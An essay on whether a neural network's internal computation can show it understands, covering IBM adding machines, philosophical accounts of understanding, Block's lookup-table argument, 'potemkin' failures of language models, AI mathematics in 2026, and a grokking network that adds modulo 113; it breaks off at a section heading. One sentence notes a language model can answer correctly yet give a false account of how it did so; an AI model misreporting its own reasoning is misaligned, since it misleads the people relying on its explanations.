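# Whether a Neural Network's Internal Computation Can Show That It Understands

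## The question and the three kinds of criteria

Artificial neural networks are computer programs that learn from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Some add numbers, and others translate or work through long chains of inference. Researchers in a young field called mechanistic interpretability have begun to trace the internal computations that produce the networks' answers. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what these findings show. People who agree on every detail of how a network reaches its answers can still disagree about whether it understands what it is doing, because they hold different views of what understanding is.

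The disagreement arises even over simple addition. In the early 1960s IBM sold two computers that added numbers in different ways. The 1620 added, subtracted and multiplied by looking up results in tables stored in fixed areas of its memory, according to its manual (IBM, 1965). The 1401 had circuits that calculated the sums, as *Qui-binary arithmetic* (2015) describes. Keith Falkner, in a 2015 e-mail in the archive of ibm-1401.info, points out that if someone scrambled the 1620's table, the machine could add 4 and 2 and get 7 with 1 to carry, or 17. The neighbouring entries would stay the same, because nothing in the machine linked 4 + 2 to 4 + 3.

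The 1620's table covered only pairs of single digits. For longer numbers, the machine worked through the columns and carried, like a schoolchild who has memorised the single-digit sums. This makes it less clear than the nickname suggests that the 1401 should rank above the 1620 in understanding addition. To decide whether either machine understands addition, we first have to say what there is to understand about it and what would count as understanding it.

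### What understanding is

Understanding a sentence is a matter of competence with words and their meanings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* distinguishes this from understanding why something is so, and from understanding a subject matter, which epistemologists call objectual understanding. A child may understand the sentence "two times two is four" without knowing why it is true, and an adult may understand why it is true but understand little of arithmetic. Understanding why often means grasping a cause, as when someone understands why a house burnt down. Nothing causes two times two to be four, so in arithmetic understanding why would have to mean grasping some looser kind of dependence. The IBM machines received digits, not sentences, so the only question about them is whether they understood the subject matter. A language model receives sentences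 about sums, which makes it easy to confuse one kind of understanding with another.

Understanding also seems to differ from knowing. A person can know that it is raining and know almost nothing about rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) includes a case from the philosopher Alison Hills, in which someone accepts on another person's word that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy. This person has the right belief and the right reason for it, but may barely grasp how the reason supports the conclusion.

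Philosophers disagree about whether understanding is a kind of knowledge. The epistemologist Jonathan Kvanvig imagines a reader whose dyslexia happens to turn every falsehood in a bad history book into a truth. He holds that this reader could come to understand the period, although that sort of luck rules out knowledge. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, argues that luck can spoil understanding just as it spoils knowledge. The dispute matters for machines because philosophers standardly take knowledge to involve belief, and it is controversial whether any AI system has beliefs. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, suggest that other representations could take the place of beliefs if they carry similar causal or explanatory content.

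Feeling that one understands something is poor evidence that one does. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people who think they understand how a helicopter gets its lift or how pedalling drives a bicycle are often badly mistaken. The philosopher Henk de Regt therefore treats the feeling as neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. This leaves open whether a being with no conscious experience could understand anything. Chen and colleagues report that some recent writers give conscious imagination a large role in understanding. On this view, reading that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth conveys less than seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn. The view is somewhat plausible for grief or love, but it is hard to see what experience would contribute to understanding addition. One can ask whether a network understands addition without first deciding whether it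 is conscious.

Philosophers of quite different schools tie understanding to seeing connections. A student who has only memorised facts from a textbook lacks a sense of how they bear on one another, and more facts of the same kind would not help. In a passage that Christian Georg Martin quotes, Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote of an understanding that consists in "seeing connections", though he was discussing the use of our words, not arithmetic. Kvanvig describes understanding as a grasp of explanatory and conceptual connections between pieces of information. Grimm (2011), in *The Value of Understanding*, traces the idea to the Greek *episteme*, which several scholars now translate as something close to understanding, roughly the good of seeing how the parts of the world are systematically related.

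The connections in addition are easy to state. Swapping the two numbers doesn't change the sum, raising one of them by one raises the sum by one, and subtraction undoes addition. Anyone who grasps this can see from 4 + 3 = 7 that 17 is the wrong entry for 4 + 2.

Accounts of understanding disagree about what grasping is. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Grimm holds that to grasp a system is to be able to work out how changing one part would or would not affect the rest. Hills lists six abilities, including explaining the matter in one's own words and drawing the parallel conclusion in a similar case. Others emphasize knowing or evaluating explanations. Understanding also comes in degrees, and *Explicating objectual understanding* holds that the threshold for saying outright that someone understands depends on the context. It may therefore be a mistake to expect a yes-or-no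 answer about whether the 1620 understands.

### Three kinds of criteria

Philosophers wrote most of these accounts with people in mind. For machines, the proposals fall into three kinds.

A behavioural criterion counts a system as understanding if it responds correctly over a wide enough range of inputs and tasks. A sealed calculator that adds whatever numbers it receives meets this criterion, whatever is inside it, but a list of sums that stops at 99 + 99 fails because it has no answer for 100 + 1. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagines a pupil learning to write out the series of natural numbers and asks how far he must get before we may say he has mastered the system. Wittgenstein answers that no limit can be stated. He maintains that "the application is still a criterion of understanding" in reply to the suggestion that understanding is an inner state that produces the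 correct use, and that writing out numbers merely applies it. The standard worry about behavioural criteria is that a large enough table would pass any finite test.

A structural criterion requires a system's internal states and steps to reflect the structure of the subject matter. Adding hours by moving the hand of a clock meets this criterion. The positions on the clock face form a ring, as the hours do, so moving the hand five places from nine lands on two. A shuffled list of all 144 sums of two hours gives the same answers but fails the criterion. Researchers have trained a small neural network on this kind of addition, with 113 positions instead of 12.

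But demanding one particular structure would be a mistake. Wittgenstein describes someone who sees the numbers 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 and exclaims that he can continue the series. He may have tried formulas until n² + n − 1 fitted, noticed that the differences run 4, 6, 8, 10, or simply recognised the series. The formula might even occur to him without his understanding it.

A functional criterion concerns what inner states do, regardless of what they are made of. In column addition, for example, a state counts as a carry if it arises whenever a column totals ten or more and adds one to the next column. A lever, a relay or a pattern of activity in a network could do this, so an adding machine with a working carry lever meets the criterion, at least for this part of addition. An inner record of the carry does not meet it if no later step uses that record. As a human parallel, Chen and colleagues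 say we might hesitate to credit someone with understanding Newton's law of gravitation if they commonly misapply it, even if research showed that their brain encodes the law.

The structural and functional criteria often agree, since structure that reflects a subject is usually used in the computation. They disagree when the structure has no effect, as with the unused carry. Functional descriptions also vary in detail. The 1620 and the 1401 have the same organisation when described in terms of columns and carries, but not when the description includes how each one obtains 4 + 2.

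### Ground and evidence

A ground makes it true that a system understands, while evidence gives someone reason to believe that it does. Chen and colleagues show how much trouble comes from confusing the two, using a pair of invented programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a finite set of observations and, on some assessment, is right for 83% of the inputs. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. It is right for only 76% because the formula leaves out air friction.

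A hypothetical Dr Benchmark says that LOOK-UP understands falling objects more deeply than EQUATION does, because performance is at least part of understanding. A hypothetical Dr Decode says that EQUATION understands them more deeply, because performance is only indirect evidence of understanding and EQUATION's internal structure captures something about how the distances come about. They agree on all the facts, and more data of the same kind would not resolve their disagreement.

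The distinction changes what we can learn by looking inside a network. On a behavioural criterion, a network's internal computation can be excellent evidence that it understands, but never what its understanding consists in. The computation is useful evidence because nobody can test every input. For example, if we find ½gt² inside a program, we know how it will answer for times that no one has tried. On a structural or functional criterion, understanding consists in the computation itself, so finding the right algorithm inside a network can count as finding understanding. Correct answers are then fallible evidence of understanding, because different computations can produce the same answers.

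Wittgenstein objected to calling knowledge a state of the mind partly because he thought such a state ought to have a second criterion, a knowledge of how the apparatus is constructed "quite apart from what it does". Nobody in his day had such knowledge of the brain of a person doing sums, but researchers now have a fair amount of it for some trained networks.

### Trained networks and how researchers read them

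A neural network consists of layers of simple units, or neurons, with a numerical weight on each connection between them. As Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain, each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, applies a fixed function to the total and passes the result to the next layer:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

With inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and −1, the total is −2. If f replaces negative totals with zero, which is a common choice, the unit outputs 0. A layer's activations are the numbers it computes for a given input. They change with the input, while the weights are fixed after training.

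Training sets the weights. A network learning addition starts with arbitrary weights, so when it receives 7 and 5, it returns something useless. A loss function expresses the error as a single number, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that number. After many repetitions, sometimes billions, the network performs well, though nobody has given it a rule for carrying.

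A large language model is a very large network of this sort. Its developers train it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in enormous quantities of text, and then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. A system's training objective does not fully describe what the system comes to do. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that a model only predicts tokens because it was trained to predict them.

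Researchers look for features and circuits to find out what a network has learned to do. A feature is a pattern or direction in the activations that corresponds to a property of the input, such as whether a noun is plural. A circuit is a part of the network that carries out an identifiable computation. Inspecting single units is rarely enough, because language models represent far more features than they have units and pack them into overlapping directions, as Kelly notes in *Beyond Pattern Matching*.

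A simple example from grammar illustrates the methods. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should rate "are" as more likely than "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. A probe is a small additional model that researchers train to read off a property from the activations, here whether the subject is plural. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. An intervention changes an inner state to see how the output changes, and removing a part is called ablation. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment in which Lasri and colleagues erased the information about number from a model's activations and the model got worse at verb agreement, which is strong evidence that it had relied on that information. A claim about causal role therefore needs an intervention, although a probe can support a claim about structure.

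The neuroscientist David Marr supplied a vocabulary for sorting such findings. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, summarise his three levels of analysis:

- the computational level, which covers what problem a system solves and why;
- the algorithmic level, which covers the representations and the procedure by which it solves the problem;
- the implementational level, which covers the physical medium that runs the procedure.

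The 1620 and the 1401 solved the same problem, and IBM built both from transistors and magnetic-core memory. They differed at the algorithmic level.

In a language model, the middle level is the least understood. Engineers understand the hardware, the matrix multiplications are fully specified, and the developers chose the training objective, yet Keller and Eisenmann point out that none of this reveals the procedure behind a given decision. Kelly finds the same gap in the popular label "pattern matching", which describes the task reasonably accurately but gives almost no information about the algorithm. A behavioural criterion concerns only Marr's top level, while structural and functional criteria require the middle one. A functional criterion expressly disregards the medium.

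### Understanding as a relation between a system and a target

Chen and colleagues, in a review in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, treat understanding as a relation between a system and a target, and insist that any claim should specify both. The system may be a whole class of models, one trained model with its weights frozen, a trained model with access to tools, or a model and a human working as a unit. The target can be just as ambiguous, since "language" might mean word meanings or English syntax. Much of the puzzle about the 1620 comes from leaving the target vague. The machine merely retrieved the sums of single digits, but it added longer numbers by carrying out a procedure that used those sums.

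They then sort accounts of the relation into two families. On model-based accounts, understanding consists in a system's internal properties, such as its representations or algorithms. On ability-based accounts, it consists in performance or patterns of behaviour. Both can rank EQUATION above LOOK-UP. Model-based accounts can do so because EQUATION explicitly represents how distance depends on time, and ability-based accounts can do so because it gives answers for times missing from LOOK-UP's table.

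The two families can differ more sharply in how they judge real systems. One model in the review predicted taxi routes well, but the street map implicit in its predictions contained impossible streets. The model can count as understanding the routes it predicts under an ability-based account, but under a model-based account there is good reason not to credit it with understanding the city.

Defenders of model-based accounts must say which internal properties matter and find reliable ways to detect them. Defenders of ability-based accounts must infer a general ability from a finite record of answers, and Chen and colleagues observe that this difficulty is one reason researchers look inside a system.

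Behavioural criteria belong with the ability-based accounts and structural criteria with the model-based ones. The functional criterion has no matching family of accounts. Causal roles are internal properties, which suggests the model-based family, but the criterion also requires that inner states make a difference, and Chen and colleagues ask whether a demand for behavioural effects "sneaks in" an ability-based commitment. It need not, because an inner state can affect other inner states without affecting behaviour. In an adding machine, for example, a carry changes the next column even if the printer is broken and no answer comes out. The functional criterion is better seen as a model-based account that counts only internal properties with the right causes and effects.

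The framework also allows two further requirements, one about experience and one about history, to be added to either family. The history requirement limits what any study of inner computation could establish. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learnt about a patient called Alex from their conversations. Conversations with a different Alex, whom the program has never met, would have left it in exactly the same internal state. If the program understands the first Alex and not the second, a complete record of its weights and activations could not show which of the two it understands. This requirement is much less relevant to understanding addition, which involves no particular individual.

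## Whether correct performance is enough

Teachers judge whether a pupil understands addition from her answers, without seeing inside her head. Under a behavioural criterion, giving good enough answers is what understanding consists of, so no discovery about the workings of a system that gives such answers could show that it doesn't understand.

### From Turing's test to abilities

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave this idea a general form in 1949. To call a glass brittle is to say that it would break easily if struck. According to Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ryle did not think of brittleness as a hidden state that causes the breaking, and behaviourists treat mental words in the same way. On this view, saying that a pupil understands addition means saying what answers she would give, including to sums that nobody ever sets her.

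A year later the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test for machines. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in other rooms for a fixed time, such as an hour, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Turing was willing to treat passing as sufficient for intelligence but not necessary, so a machine that failed might still be intelligent. A later text included in edX's *24.09x Minds and Machines* describes this as an especially influential behaviourist definition of intelligence. "Intelligence" here means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else, so the debate also bears on understanding.

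Taken literally, the test depends too much on the judge. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone typed a sentence containing "father", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. A more suspicious judge could make the opposite mistake and fail an intelligent machine because its style seemed mechanical.

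Block therefore strengthens the proposal before he attacks it. In his version, intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks, even if the system never uses it. He doubts that anyone could define "sensibly" without using mental terms, but he assumes for the sake of argument that someone could. This difficulty doesn't arise for addition modulo 113, because arithmetic determines which answers are right.

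This version withstands objections that had defeated behaviourist accounts of pain and desire. One was that no fixed pattern of behaviour matches a desire, since someone who wants an ice cream will not reach for the cone if he thinks it is a tube of axle grease. But a mistaken belief or a paralysed arm can stop a person from showing a capacity without removing it. Another was that an actor can imitate pain without feeling any, but it is hard to see how anyone could imitate intelligence perfectly without having it.

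More recent accounts of understanding as an ability ask for a good deal more than answers. Take the fact that 60 + 70 makes 17 modulo 113. The reason is that the ordinary sum is 130, which is 17 more than 113. On Alison Hills's account, someone who understands why this is so can, in the right circumstances:

- follow another person's explanation of it;
- explain it in her own words;
- conclude that the answer is 17 from the information that 130 is 17 more than 113;
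- draw the matching conclusion in a similar case, for example that 61 + 70 makes 18;
- give the right reason when she learns that the answer is 17;
- give the right reason when she learns the answer in the similar case.

A machine that outputs only sums could have at most the two abilities to draw conclusions. Hills herself discusses the objection that a creature without language might still understand, in which case understanding would not require the abilities to follow and give explanations. Even a system that has language can have some of the abilities without the others. A language model, for example, can add two numbers correctly and give a false account of how it did so.

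Emily Sullivan, in *Understanding: not know-how*, accepts that understanding why something is so involves abilities such as drawing conclusions and constructing explanations. She argues that ordinary knowledge of facts involves the same abilities, so they give no reason to classify understanding as know-how. If she is right, a machine with all six of these abilities would show something closer to knowledge than to skill.

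Jeremy Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, defends an ability account of understanding for all of mathematics. If a teacher says that a student understands the concept of a group in algebra and is asked what she means, she will probably describe what the student can do, such as state the definition, recognise groups and apply theorems about them. Avigad thinks a theory of understanding can describe these abilities without specifying whether they belong to a student, an algorithm, a neural network or a community of mathematicians.

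Avigad places his view nearer to accounts based on mental representations than to behaviourism, which it resembles. He treats some abilities as parts of others: adding long numbers requires being able to add single digits and keep track of place value. A list of correct sums does not establish how an ability is put together. He also quotes the mathematician William Thurston on people new to computers, who print out the first 10,000 primes and then find that they wanted understanding, not a collection of answers.

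### Block's stored conversations

Block argues that even a perfect capacity to answer is not enough. His argument runs as follows:

1. If the capacity to respond sensibly is sufficient for intelligence, then anything with that capacity is intelligent.
2. People can type only finitely many different conversations in an hour, so a team of programmers could in principle list all those in which one party's replies are sensible.
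3. A machine that did nothing but look up its replies in this list would have the capacity to respond sensibly to anything.
4. Such a machine would have no intelligence.
5. Therefore the capacity to respond sensibly is not sufficient for intelligence.

When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B and C and types the fourth sentence of one of them. To keep the replies convincing, the programmers might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

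The argument depends almost entirely on its fourth step. Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He compares the machine to Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones read about this trick in a comic book, so his games are not evidence of his own ability.

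The machine seems to lack intelligence even if nobody decided in advance what it would say. Block points out that its stored conversations could logically have come into existence without any programmers, and the machine would still work exactly as before. This is a reason to doubt that the programmers' role, rather than the machine's inner processing, explains why it lacks intelligence.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it, a doctrine he calls psychologism. The doctrine rules out some kinds of processing but doesn't require any particular kind, so he would still count Martians as intelligent if they turned out to reason by quite different mechanisms from ours. He admits that he can't say what "richness" of processing the machine lacks, but argues that he doesn't need to, because we can reject a definition of life that counts paper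 clips as alive before we have a good definition of our own.

Nobody could build the machine. Block takes an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words and supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. With a hundred sentences in an hour, the number of conversations is

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰,

which is more than the number of particles in the universe. He suggests saving space by arranging the conversations as a tree, with a single reply stored for each remark the judge could make. The judge would have fifty turns, so on the same assumptions the tree would still need 10⁷⁵⁰ branches.

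### A table that anyone can build

A machine that always adds correctly modulo 113 by looking up the answer in a table could actually be built. The table needs 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries, and each answer fits in seven bits, so the whole table takes up about 11 kilobytes. A person who wrote down an answer every five seconds would finish it in under eighteen hours. Given 60 and 70, the machine goes to row 60 and column 70 and outputs 17.

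The change of scale makes premise four harder to use. Few people would call the table intelligent, but few would call a pocket calculator intelligent either, and a calculator works out its answers. The intuition about toasters therefore doesn't distinguish looking up a sum from calculating it. The difference is that the table's entries, like the IBM 1620's, aren't linked to one another. If understanding requires a grasp of such links, the table has no understanding, however good its answers are. A convinced behaviourist can reply that the table understands addition modulo 113 as well as anything could. This reply is less absurd than saying that the conversation machine thinks, because it attributes so little to the table.

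Several common replies to Block don't work against the small table. The most common is that his machine is physically impossible. Block answers that behaviourists were making a claim about what intelligence is, so a counterexample refutes them even if it is only possible in principle. The small table has only 12,769 entries and can be built, so the objection doesn't apply to it.

Another reply, that a table cannot deal with cases it has not stored, does not apply to the small table, which has stored them all. A critic could ask for sums modulo 114 instead. The table would fail, but so would a dial with 113 positions that adds by turning, so this requirement would rule out a machine that calculates as well as one that looks up answers.

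Unseen cases matter more when a system has learned from examples. If a network correctly answers pairs that were not in its training data, it cannot have stored those answers from that data. Researchers used this reasoning when studying the small network that learned addition modulo 113, which memorised its training pairs before it could answer the others. Success on new pairs is good evidence about how the network now gets its answers. By a purely behavioural criterion, though, the trained network and the table would still be equal, because they would have the same capacity to answer.

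Critics of Block also object that he fixes the length of the test in advance. He replies that people have limits too, and that no human could pass a test lasting five hundred years. A critic who answers that our language mechanisms could go on forever with unlimited memory is describing inner mechanisms, which a behaviourist cannot do. The objection doesn't apply to the small table, because with one extra place to hold a running total, it can add a list of any length. For example, 60 and 70 give 17, and adding 100 gives 4.

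The computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avert an exponential explosion of search. A behaviourist could add a requirement to the criterion that the machine avoid such an explosion. This would exclude the conversation machine, whose list grows exponentially with the length of the test. Block answers that a behaviourist who adds this requirement concedes his point, because it sets a condition on how the machine arrives at its replies. The requirement also would not exclude the small table, because a table for addition modulo n has only n² entries, which is a million for a modulus of 1,000.

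One reply that still holds is that giving sums is too little behaviour to count as understanding addition. An examiner could ask the system to explain why 60 + 70 makes 17, or to find a wrong entry in someone else's table. The table can do neither. By the standards of Hills and Avigad, it has hardly any of the relevant abilities, and an examiner can establish this without looking at its internal workings.

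The weakness of this defence is that any further task with a limited number of questions could have its own table. Once the tasks include free conversation, the table becomes as large as Block's and nobody can build it. If his fourth premise is right, we therefore cannot learn what understanding consists in from a demanding behavioural test, but passing one is strong evidence that a real machine is doing something other than looking up whole answers. Its method may still be unimpressive. Block suggests that a modest stock of stored conversations, combined with tricks like Weizenbaum's, might do as well in a long test as most people, because they get bored and stop paying attention.

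### Correct definitions and failed applications

Exams work for people because people go wrong in a limited number of ways. A pupil who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will expose the mistake. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that language models may go wrong in other ways, in which case passing an exam written for people would show much less about a model than about a person.

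They make this precise by treating an interpretation of a concept as a function f that assigns 1 to each valid use of the concept and 0 to each invalid one. The correct interpretation is f\*. A keystone is a smallest set of instances S such that, for every interpretation f that a human might hold,

if f(x) = f\*(x) for all x in S, then f = f\*.

A model has "potemkin understanding" of a concept if it correctly answers a keystone, which is a set of questions that a person could get entirely right only by understanding the concept, but still interprets the concept incorrectly. The name comes from Potemkin villages, the fake villages that supposedly hid the absence of real ones.

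To illustrate the definition, suppose people made only two mistakes about addition modulo 113, either forgetting to wrap round or wrapping at 112. For 60 + 70 they would answer 130 or 18, so any person who answered 17 would have to understand the rule, and this one question would be a keystone. A version of the small table with one wrong entry elsewhere would also give 17, so it would pass the test despite containing an error.

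Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. On the concepts they had defined correctly, they got about 40% of the questions wrong when they had to produce an example under given constraints, and about 40% wrong when they had to edit one.

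The models did better at classifying things as examples or non-examples. Their reported failure rate is 0.55 on a scale where 1 corresponds to guessing, so they were wrong about 27% of the time. Another version of the paper, by Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025), gives an overall rate of 0.44, although its rates for the seven models average 0.55.

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. It then had to complete a verse with a word that rhymed with "out", and chose "soft". When asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly answered no. Mancoridis and colleagues hold that no human would give this combination of answers.

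They also had models produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then judge, in a separate query, whether it was an example. GPT-4o's judgment contradicted its first response about 32% of the time. For o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, the figure was less than 2%. In another experiment, a model wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, correctly answered that they were third cousins, and then marked that answer wrong when asked to grade it.

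The LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that the researchers didn't give the tests to people, so nobody knows how often humans who can define a concept fail to apply it. It adds that students often memorise definitions for examinations, which casts doubt on the idea that a definition is a keystone even for people. It also finds the material on bias unusual, since it consisted of forty posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, labelled by behavioural scientists. Finally, the post objects to the doubled scale and halves every figure to undo it. But the paper's caption mentions scaling only for the classification scores, so the halved figures for producing and editing examples are probably too low. Despite its objections, the post accepts the results as some evidence that the models generalise badly.

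Mancoridis and colleagues had anticipated the worry about definitions. They repeated the analysis with keystones that also required several correct classifications, and later performance improved only modestly. The objection that they lack a human baseline is harder to answer, because their argument depends on a difference between people and models.

Even if the findings hold, they count against only narrow behavioural tests. The researchers found the failures by asking more questions, as an examiner would. They also infer that the models contain conflicting representations of the same idea, which goes beyond their evidence. A model might instead have one consistent representation of rhyme and fail to use it when writing verse. Outputs alone cannot distinguish these possibilities.

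The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their failure rates should not be applied to the much stronger models of 2026. *TempoBench* (2025) reports a related gap in somewhat later models, using different tasks. These later models got between 75.3% and 96.0% of the steps right when they simulated how a system behaves, but had more trouble identifying which conditions caused an outcome. Most of their mistakes involved naming more conditions than necessary. Longer reasoning made such mistakes less common, but they still accounted for at least three quarters of the errors.

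### Mathematics in 2026

By 2026 the most impressive performances were in mathematics. In April, Avigad wrote that neural systems could match gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school students, and were producing new results with only modest help from people. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had announced gold-medal results. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) cites a write-up of a proof of Erdős problem 728 that a system called Aristotle produced. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

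The largest claim came on 8 September 2026, when OpenAI announced that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The problem is whether the equations that describe fluid flow can develop a singularity, and OpenAI claims that they can. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) report that the company supplied a Lean formalisation and a manuscript that appears to contain the corresponding informal proof. They accept that a Lean formalisation secures certainty, but a program can certify only the statement it is given. People still have to judge whether that statement matches the prize problem.

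Results like these strengthen the behavioural case in one respect. Block's machine can produce only what is already in its list, and a list of known proofs can't include one that nobody has found. A system that proves an open conjecture therefore can't have looked up the whole proof, though it may have put it together from familiar pieces.

A system can also succeed without understanding by searching through a huge number of possibilities. Avigad describes satisfiability solvers, programs that settle some combinatorial problems with proofs that run to terabytes. Such a proof can be new and correct yet reflect little more than a great deal of computation. This kind of search works only for some problems, because the number of possible steps usually grows too fast for a blind search to succeed. In his view, understanding guides mathematicians through these possibilities. A long proof that a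 system found without exhaustive search is therefore better evidence of understanding than one it found by trying everything.

A single proof is still a small sample of an ability. On Avigad's account, understanding a proof includes being able to justify each step and find similar proofs. He quotes Henri Poincaré, who held that most people also want to know why the steps come in one order rather than another. Researchers could test for this understanding by removing an assumption from the theorem and asking the system which step fails, or asking it to prove a related result. The finished proof does not show whether the system could do either, and after the failures with rhyme it would be rash to assume that it could.

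Much of the public argument about AI mathematics concerns whether people understand the proofs. De Toffoli and Duede distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, whose ideas mathematicians can grasp and use. In September they were unsure whether OpenAI had supplied an intelligible proof, so they called the result an answer but not yet a solution.

The difference shows even in school algebra. If x = a² + b² and y = c² + d², then

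xy = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²,

so a product of two sums of two squares is always a sum of two squares. With 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², the formula gives 65 = 4² + 7². Anyone can check it by multiplying out, but Avigad says that this leaves the result mysterious. He prefers a proof that uses complex numbers, in which the sum of squares a² + b² measures the size of the number a + bi, and the sizes multiply when the numbers do.

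A program that printed the second proof would give its readers more insight than one that printed the first, but that would not mean it had more insight itself, since it might have copied the proof from a textbook. Block imagines someone with a photographic memory and no grasp of philosophy who keeps up a brilliant conversation by reciting lines from brilliant philosophers. Listeners could learn a lot from this person. Conversely, a system might firmly grasp an argument that no mathematician can follow.

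## How one small network learned to add

A system could answer all 12,769 problems in addition modulo 113 either by calculating or by looking up stored answers, and its outputs would not show which. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network on some of these problems and worked out from its weights and activations how it arrived at its answers.

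### What the network saw

The network is a transformer, the same design as a large language model, but with only one layer. Its input consists of three symbols: two numbers and an equals sign. At the start of training the numbers from 0 to 112 are just 113 different symbols, and nothing about the symbol for 56 marks it as the one after 55. The input passes through four stages:

- The embedding replaces each symbol with a list of 128 numbers, which training adjusts.
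- The attention layer brings information about the two numbers together at the equals sign. It has four parts, called heads, which work side by side.
- A layer of 512 neurons transforms the result.
- The output stage gives each of the 113 possible answers a score, and the highest score is the network's answer.

A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, averaged over many pairs. A network that spread its probability evenly over all 113 answers would have a loss of 4.73.

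Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the possible pairs, or about 3,830, and held back the rest for testing. Training ran for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training pairs. Accuracy on those pairs soon reached 100%, but accuracy on the held-back pairs stayed low for about 10,000 epochs before climbing to nearly 100%. This kind of late and sudden improvement is called grokking, and Alethea Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022.

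The network might have got some of the held-back pairs right by treating 71 + 55 like 55 + 71, but that would not have been enough. If the training pairs were a random sample, about 70% of the held-back pairs were missing from the training set in both orders.

### Addition by rotation

The network adds roughly as one adds hours by moving the hand of a clock. On a dial with 113 evenly spaced positions, numbered from 0, adding 55 and 71 means moving the hand from 0 by 55 positions and then by another 71. The total of 126 is one full turn plus 13, so the hand points to 13. A full turn brings the hand back to where it started, so 113 doesn't have to be subtracted separately.

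The network has no hand to turn, so it works with the coordinates of points on a circle. It places the number a at the angle wa, where

w = 2πk/113

and k is a whole number called the frequency. With k = 1, neighbouring numbers are neighbours on the circle. With k = 14, each number is 14 positions further round than the one before it. The calculation then has four steps.

1. The embedding supplies cos(wa) and sin(wa) for the first number, and cos(wb) and sin(wb) for the second.
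2. The attention layer and the neurons combine them into the coordinates of the sum:

 cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

 sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. The output stage compares the sum with every possible answer c:

 cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

4. The output stage adds up the results for several frequencies:

 score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a+b−c)/113)

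A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so every term in the last sum is 1 when c is the right answer.

For 55 + 71 with k = 1, the two numbers lie at 175.2 and 226.2 degrees. The embedding supplies the cosines −0.9965 and −0.6922 and the sines 0.0833 and −0.7217. Step 2 gives

cos(w(a+b)) = (−0.9965)(−0.6922) − (0.0833)(−0.7217) = 0.7499

and, in the same way, sin(w(a+b)) = 0.6615. These are the coordinates of the point at 41.4 degrees, which is the position of 13. In step 3 the answer 13 therefore scores 1. The answer 12 lies at 38.2 degrees and scores

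(0.7499)(0.7856) + (0.6615)(0.6188) = 0.998.

Step 2 requires multiplying one number's coordinates by the other's, and a weighted sum of inputs can't do that. The attention layer does part of the multiplication, and the neurons do the rest. Each attention head divides its attention between a and b, and the shares rise and fall like waves as the two numbers change. The head then multiplies what it copies from each number by that number's share. Nanda and colleagues found that two of the four heads produce products of this kind, each at a single frequency, while the other two mainly strengthen the signals from the embedding.

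The network looks up coordinates such as cos(wa) rather than calculating them from a, because the embedding is a table with one row for each number. The output stage also stores coordinates for each possible answer. A table of sums needs 12,769 entries, whereas the network stores coordinates for 113 numbers and 113 answers and calculates how they combine. This is a little like the IBM 1620, a computer that looked up the sums of single digits and calculated the rest.

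### Why one frequency is not enough

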